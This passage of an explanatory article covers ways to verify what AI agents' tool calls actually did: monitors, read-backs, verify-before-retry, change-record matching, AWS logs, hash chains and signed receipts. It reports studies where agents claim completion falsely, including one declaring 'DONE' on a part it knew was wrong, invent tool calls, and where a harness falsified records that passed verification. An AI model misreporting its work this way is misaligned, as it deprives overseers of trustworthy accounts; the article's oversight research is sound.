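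The monitor was tested on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks with deliberate faults. Four models each attempted 80 tasks in which a faulty response raised no error. The models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. Most of the improvement seems to come from the list of other tools included in the monitor's warnings. In a follow-up test, warnings without the list did not improve completion compared with no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

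These results don't show that the monitor can detect a wrong write, because the researchers altered only the text the agent read, not the underlying data. This is like a payment company recording a correct $40 refund while the tool's response showed -$40. The monitor could flag the negative amount. But if the tool had refunded $400 and returned "$40", the response would look normal and the monitor would have nothing to flag.

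Detection was inconsistent even for misleading responses. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested the monitor on faults modelled on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen its rules, and it caught about 46% of them. It caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but 6 of the 27 that were inside plausible text. In one comparison, the monitor added only about 7% to the cost of running the agent.

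### Reading the system back

A read-back is a separate read of the system state after a call, to test its postcondition. For the refund, the postcondition might be:

```
refunds on order 1042 for this request:   exactly one
amount:                                   $40
status:                                   pending or succeeded
```

The words "exactly one" are there to catch a double refund. Once the bank has had time to act, a second read could require the status "succeeded".

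Where possible, the read that checks a change should take a different route from the write that made it. If the refund tool mixes up two orders, its own lookup function may mix them up in the same way and return the expected answer. A small program with read-only access to the payment company's records would avoid that.

Mansoor and colleagues let their checker return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false", because a stale read can hide a refund that exists. Somebody still has to decide how long to wait before treating "unknown" as "false", and it makes sense to wait longer for a payment than for a note.

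The harness can also require the agent to look at the result before reporting success. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G tested this with computer-aided design (CAD) in *Done Is Not Correct* (2026). Agents wrote code to build 13 mechanical parts from written specifications, including a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and a program measured the parts. The researchers counted a silent failure when the agent produced a valid solid and declared it done, but at least one measurement was wrong.

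Four models attempted each part three times, which makes 156 runs for each setup:

| Setup | Silent failures | Correct parts | Correct when the agent claimed completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 (14.1%) | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements, but the agent could claim completion before seeing them for its final code | 14 (9.0%) | 64% | 68% |
| Measurements of the final code required before a claim | 5 (3.2%) | 78% | 96% |

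The harness reported sizes, volumes and hole positions but never the target values, so the agent had to check the measurements against the specification itself. Measurements alone had little effect on the accuracy of the agents' claims, but the rule about when an agent could claim completion had a large effect. The rule's effect on silent failures is less certain, because a gap as large as 14 against 5 would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the rule had no effect. Two of the four models also ran the middle setup three months after the last setup.

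Many of the silent failures came from one specification that had two reasonable readings. Excluding that specification, the number of silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144 when the harness required measurements.

An agent can see a measurement and still give a dishonest report. One agent made a bushing whose hole stopped halfway through, noted in its final message that the hole was half the required length, and still ended with "DONE". Ordinary code would be safer for comparisons this simple. The measurements also raised average input from 211 to 2,821 tokens per run.

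CAD suits read-back unusually well because a program can measure the part immediately and nobody else is editing it, which isn't true of a refund.

### Checking before a retry

A read-back is especially valuable after a timeout. The verify-before-retry algorithm from Mansoor and colleagues works like this:

1. Send the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a definite failure, accept it and stop.
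3. If the response is ambiguous, wait and then check the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition is true, return success without retrying.
5. If the result is "unknown", go round again, up to a fixed limit.
6. If the postcondition is false, send the request again with the same key.
7. If the limit runs out, return failure.

The algorithm reads the system back only after an ambiguous response. If the refund tool returns "ok" but has done nothing, step 2 treats the call as successful. To find silent divergences, the shop would have to read back after clear successes too. Step 7 can also mislead by returning "failure" when the last attempt may have worked, so "unresolved" would be more accurate.

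Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key with a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The payload is the content of the request (here, the order and the amount). The timestamp bucket is the time period in which the request falls. If the payment company doesn't support such keys, the read-back is the only protection, and two retries at nearly the same moment could still create a duplicate.

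The key's ingredients determine which requests the payment company treats as the same refund. If a second agent takes over the task and calculates its own key, or the harness recalculates the key in the next time period, the company will treat the repeated request as a new refund. But if the customer is owed two separate $40 refunds on order 1042 in one period, both requests get the same key and the company pays only one. A unique number that the shop assigns to each intended refund would avoid these problems.

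Staff can use a key to find the refund that belongs to a logged call if the payment company stores the key with the refund and the gateway's redaction rules haven't hidden it in the log. The key alone doesn't show that the refund exists or that the amount is right.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in 300 simulated runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent either activated a customer or recorded an invoice, the two tasks described earlier, while the simulator introduced faults at three levels. For example, the probability of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%. Each row below compares 25 runs of each method.

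| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, verify first | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

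Overall, runs with duplicates fell from 74 to 18 of 150, while successful runs rose from 133 to 149. However, the comparison favors the method because the baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking the system and to leave out idempotency keys. An agent without those instructions might have looked up the customer before trying again. The experiment is good evidence that blind retries cause harm, but it doesn't show how much the method would improve on an ordinary agent.

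A separate run on the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for blind retries. The gap between 80% and 72% may well be due to chance.

The remaining duplicates would be easy to miss. At the high fault level, every verified run of the customer task counted as a success, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate. Stale reads likely caused some of these duplicates.

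### A log of calls and a history of state

Read-back tests a postcondition that somebody thought of in advance. An independent change record can also reveal changes that nobody expected.

For the shop's own database, the usual technique is change data capture. The database keeps a list of committed changes for recovery, and change data capture copies them into a separate record. That record includes edits by staff, customers and triggers as well as the agent's. The order tool can link its update to a logged call by saving the call's trace identifier in the same transaction. If the update fires a trigger that changes the stock count, that change is part of the same transaction, so a reader can attribute it to the call too.

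Amazon's cloud business, AWS, logs calls and records the history of state in separate services. CloudTrail records calls to the AWS API, and AWS Config records how the configuration of resources such as servers and firewalls has changed over time. Suppose the shop has another agent that manages its servers, and it removes a firewall rule.

| | CloudTrail | AWS Config |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry covers | An API call | A resource at one point in time |
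| What it shows here | Who asked to remove which rule, and the response | Which rules the firewall had afterwards |
| Where the information comes from | The request and the response | A separate read of the firewall |

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the contents of an entry, including the caller's identity, the action, its parameters and, for actions that make changes, any response elements. Because AWS creates the entry, CloudTrail can record a call that the agent made from a shell without going through the gateway, but it is still a log of requests and responses.

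AWS Config is closer to an automatic read-back. When somebody removes a firewall rule, AWS Config reads the firewall's new settings and those of the servers that use it. It also checks resources periodically to find changes made outside the API.

An investigator can join all three records if the identifiers survive:

```
gateway log    remove_rule              AWS request req_52
CloudTrail     request req_52           event ev_31
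AWS Config     related event ev_31      rule no longer present
```

The first link requires the tool's developer to include the AWS request identifier in the tool's response. For the second, AWS Config can list the CloudTrail events behind a configuration. According to the documentation of Amazonka, a programming library for AWS, any events listed are the ones that initiated the current configuration. If the list is empty, the investigator has to match by resource and time instead.

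Neither record is immediate or complete. CloudTrail typically delivers an event within 15 minutes of the call, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, and it normally omits request parameters larger than 100 KB. AWS Config usually records a change soon after detecting it, but AWS promises only its best effort. Config covers only supported resource types, and the customer pays for each configuration it records, as Digital Cloud Training's *AWS Config* notes. Neither service would help with the $40 refund, because the payment company keeps that record.

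### Ten logged writes and eleven changes

Suppose the shop compares one hour of the gateway log with the change record of its order database. The log contains 10 writes that returned "ok", and the database recorded 11 changes:

```
gateway log                          change record
w1–w8   eight updates                c1–c8   same orders, same values
w9      order 1057, refunded         none
w10     order 1061, refund $40       c9      order 1061, refund $35
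none                                 c10     stock of blue mugs, 11 to 12
none                                 c11     order 1070, new address
```

In the eight matching pairs, the trace identifier, the order and the new value all agree. This is strong evidence that those calls changed the database as logged. It doesn't show that any customer received money, or that the agent was right to make the changes.

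Call w9 has no matching change. The tool may have returned "ok" before the database rejected the transaction, or it may have written to a test copy. Perhaps the order was already marked "refunded" and the change record lists only values that changed. Changes may also be recorded late, so the change record should cover a longer period than the log. Otherwise a call in the last minute of the hour could appear to have had no effect. Staff should read order 1057 directly before repeating the call.

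For order 1061, the agent requested a $40 refund and the database recorded $35. The cause could be a bug or a rule that limits refunds to what the customer paid after a discount. The full response to the call might show which, if the gateway kept it. A program that compares these amounts should convert units first, or it will report $40 and 4,000 cents as different.

The last two changes have no logged call. The stock change belongs to the same transaction as c3, which marked another order as refunded, so a trigger probably made it. The new address came from the website's database login, so the customer probably entered it. If c11 had come from the order tool's login, it would be more worrying, because the MCP server might have repeated a request, the agent might have bypassed the gateway, or the gateway might have lost a log entry.

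So two of the 10 writes need investigation, and both may be harmless. Comparing only the totals would have shown a difference of one. Looking up each logged call would have found the problems with w9 and w10 but not the two changes without a call.

Without shared identifiers, staff would have to match calls to changes by order, value and time. If two agents each tried to refund $40 on the same order and only one refund existed, staff couldn't tell which attempt had worked. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical email whose log entry lacks such an identifier, and the server log that should contain its approval has been lost. Zhao classes the case as "undecidable" because the approval may have existed even though it isn't in the surviving records.

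Logged calls are also hard to match to changes when other people or programs can change the same system. In another of Zhao's cases, an agent's log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The mail gateway's record would be much easier to interpret if each agent had its own account.

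Zhao also points out that disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If staff confirm that w10 changed the wrong amount, that one case disproves the claim that every write took effect as logged. To support the claim, the shop would need an independent record of every write in the period, and every write would have to match it.

Once the identifiers are in place, the comparison takes little computing time. Most of the work is mapping each tool's arguments to database fields and explaining whatever remains unmatched. A busy shop may have thousands of customer edits a day, so it would make sense to set aside changes made under the website's login before staff review the rest.

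### What hash chains and signed receipts prove

This matching assumes that nobody has altered the records. A hash chain helps to check that. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. CloudTrail applies the idea to whole files. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes hourly digest files that contain the hashes of recent log files and the digital signature of the previous digest file. Customers can use them to detect whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since CloudTrail delivered it.

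*AuditWeave* (2026) presents a logging system built on hash chains. Somebody who controls the storage could change an entry and recalculate the whole chain, so the paper recommends publishing the latest hash outside the storage, for instance with an independent timestamping service. The recalculated chain would then no longer match the published hash.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

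Comparison with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness of the traffic between harness and model, and compared it with the harness's records in both directions. In one test, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 clean ones. Without the ledger, a model reading a different set of records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. The ledger could show whether the harness had recorded a response faithfully, but not whether a payment company had made the refund.

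*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a system in which the harness signs a receipt for each tool call with a secret key that the model never sees. The signature covers the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. If the agent cites a call that never happened, no valid receipt exists for it. In tests on artificial examples, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Anyone who obtains the key can forge receipts, so the receipts offer little protection against a dishonest operator of the harness.

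Basu states plainly that a receipt remains valid when the tool returns wrong data.
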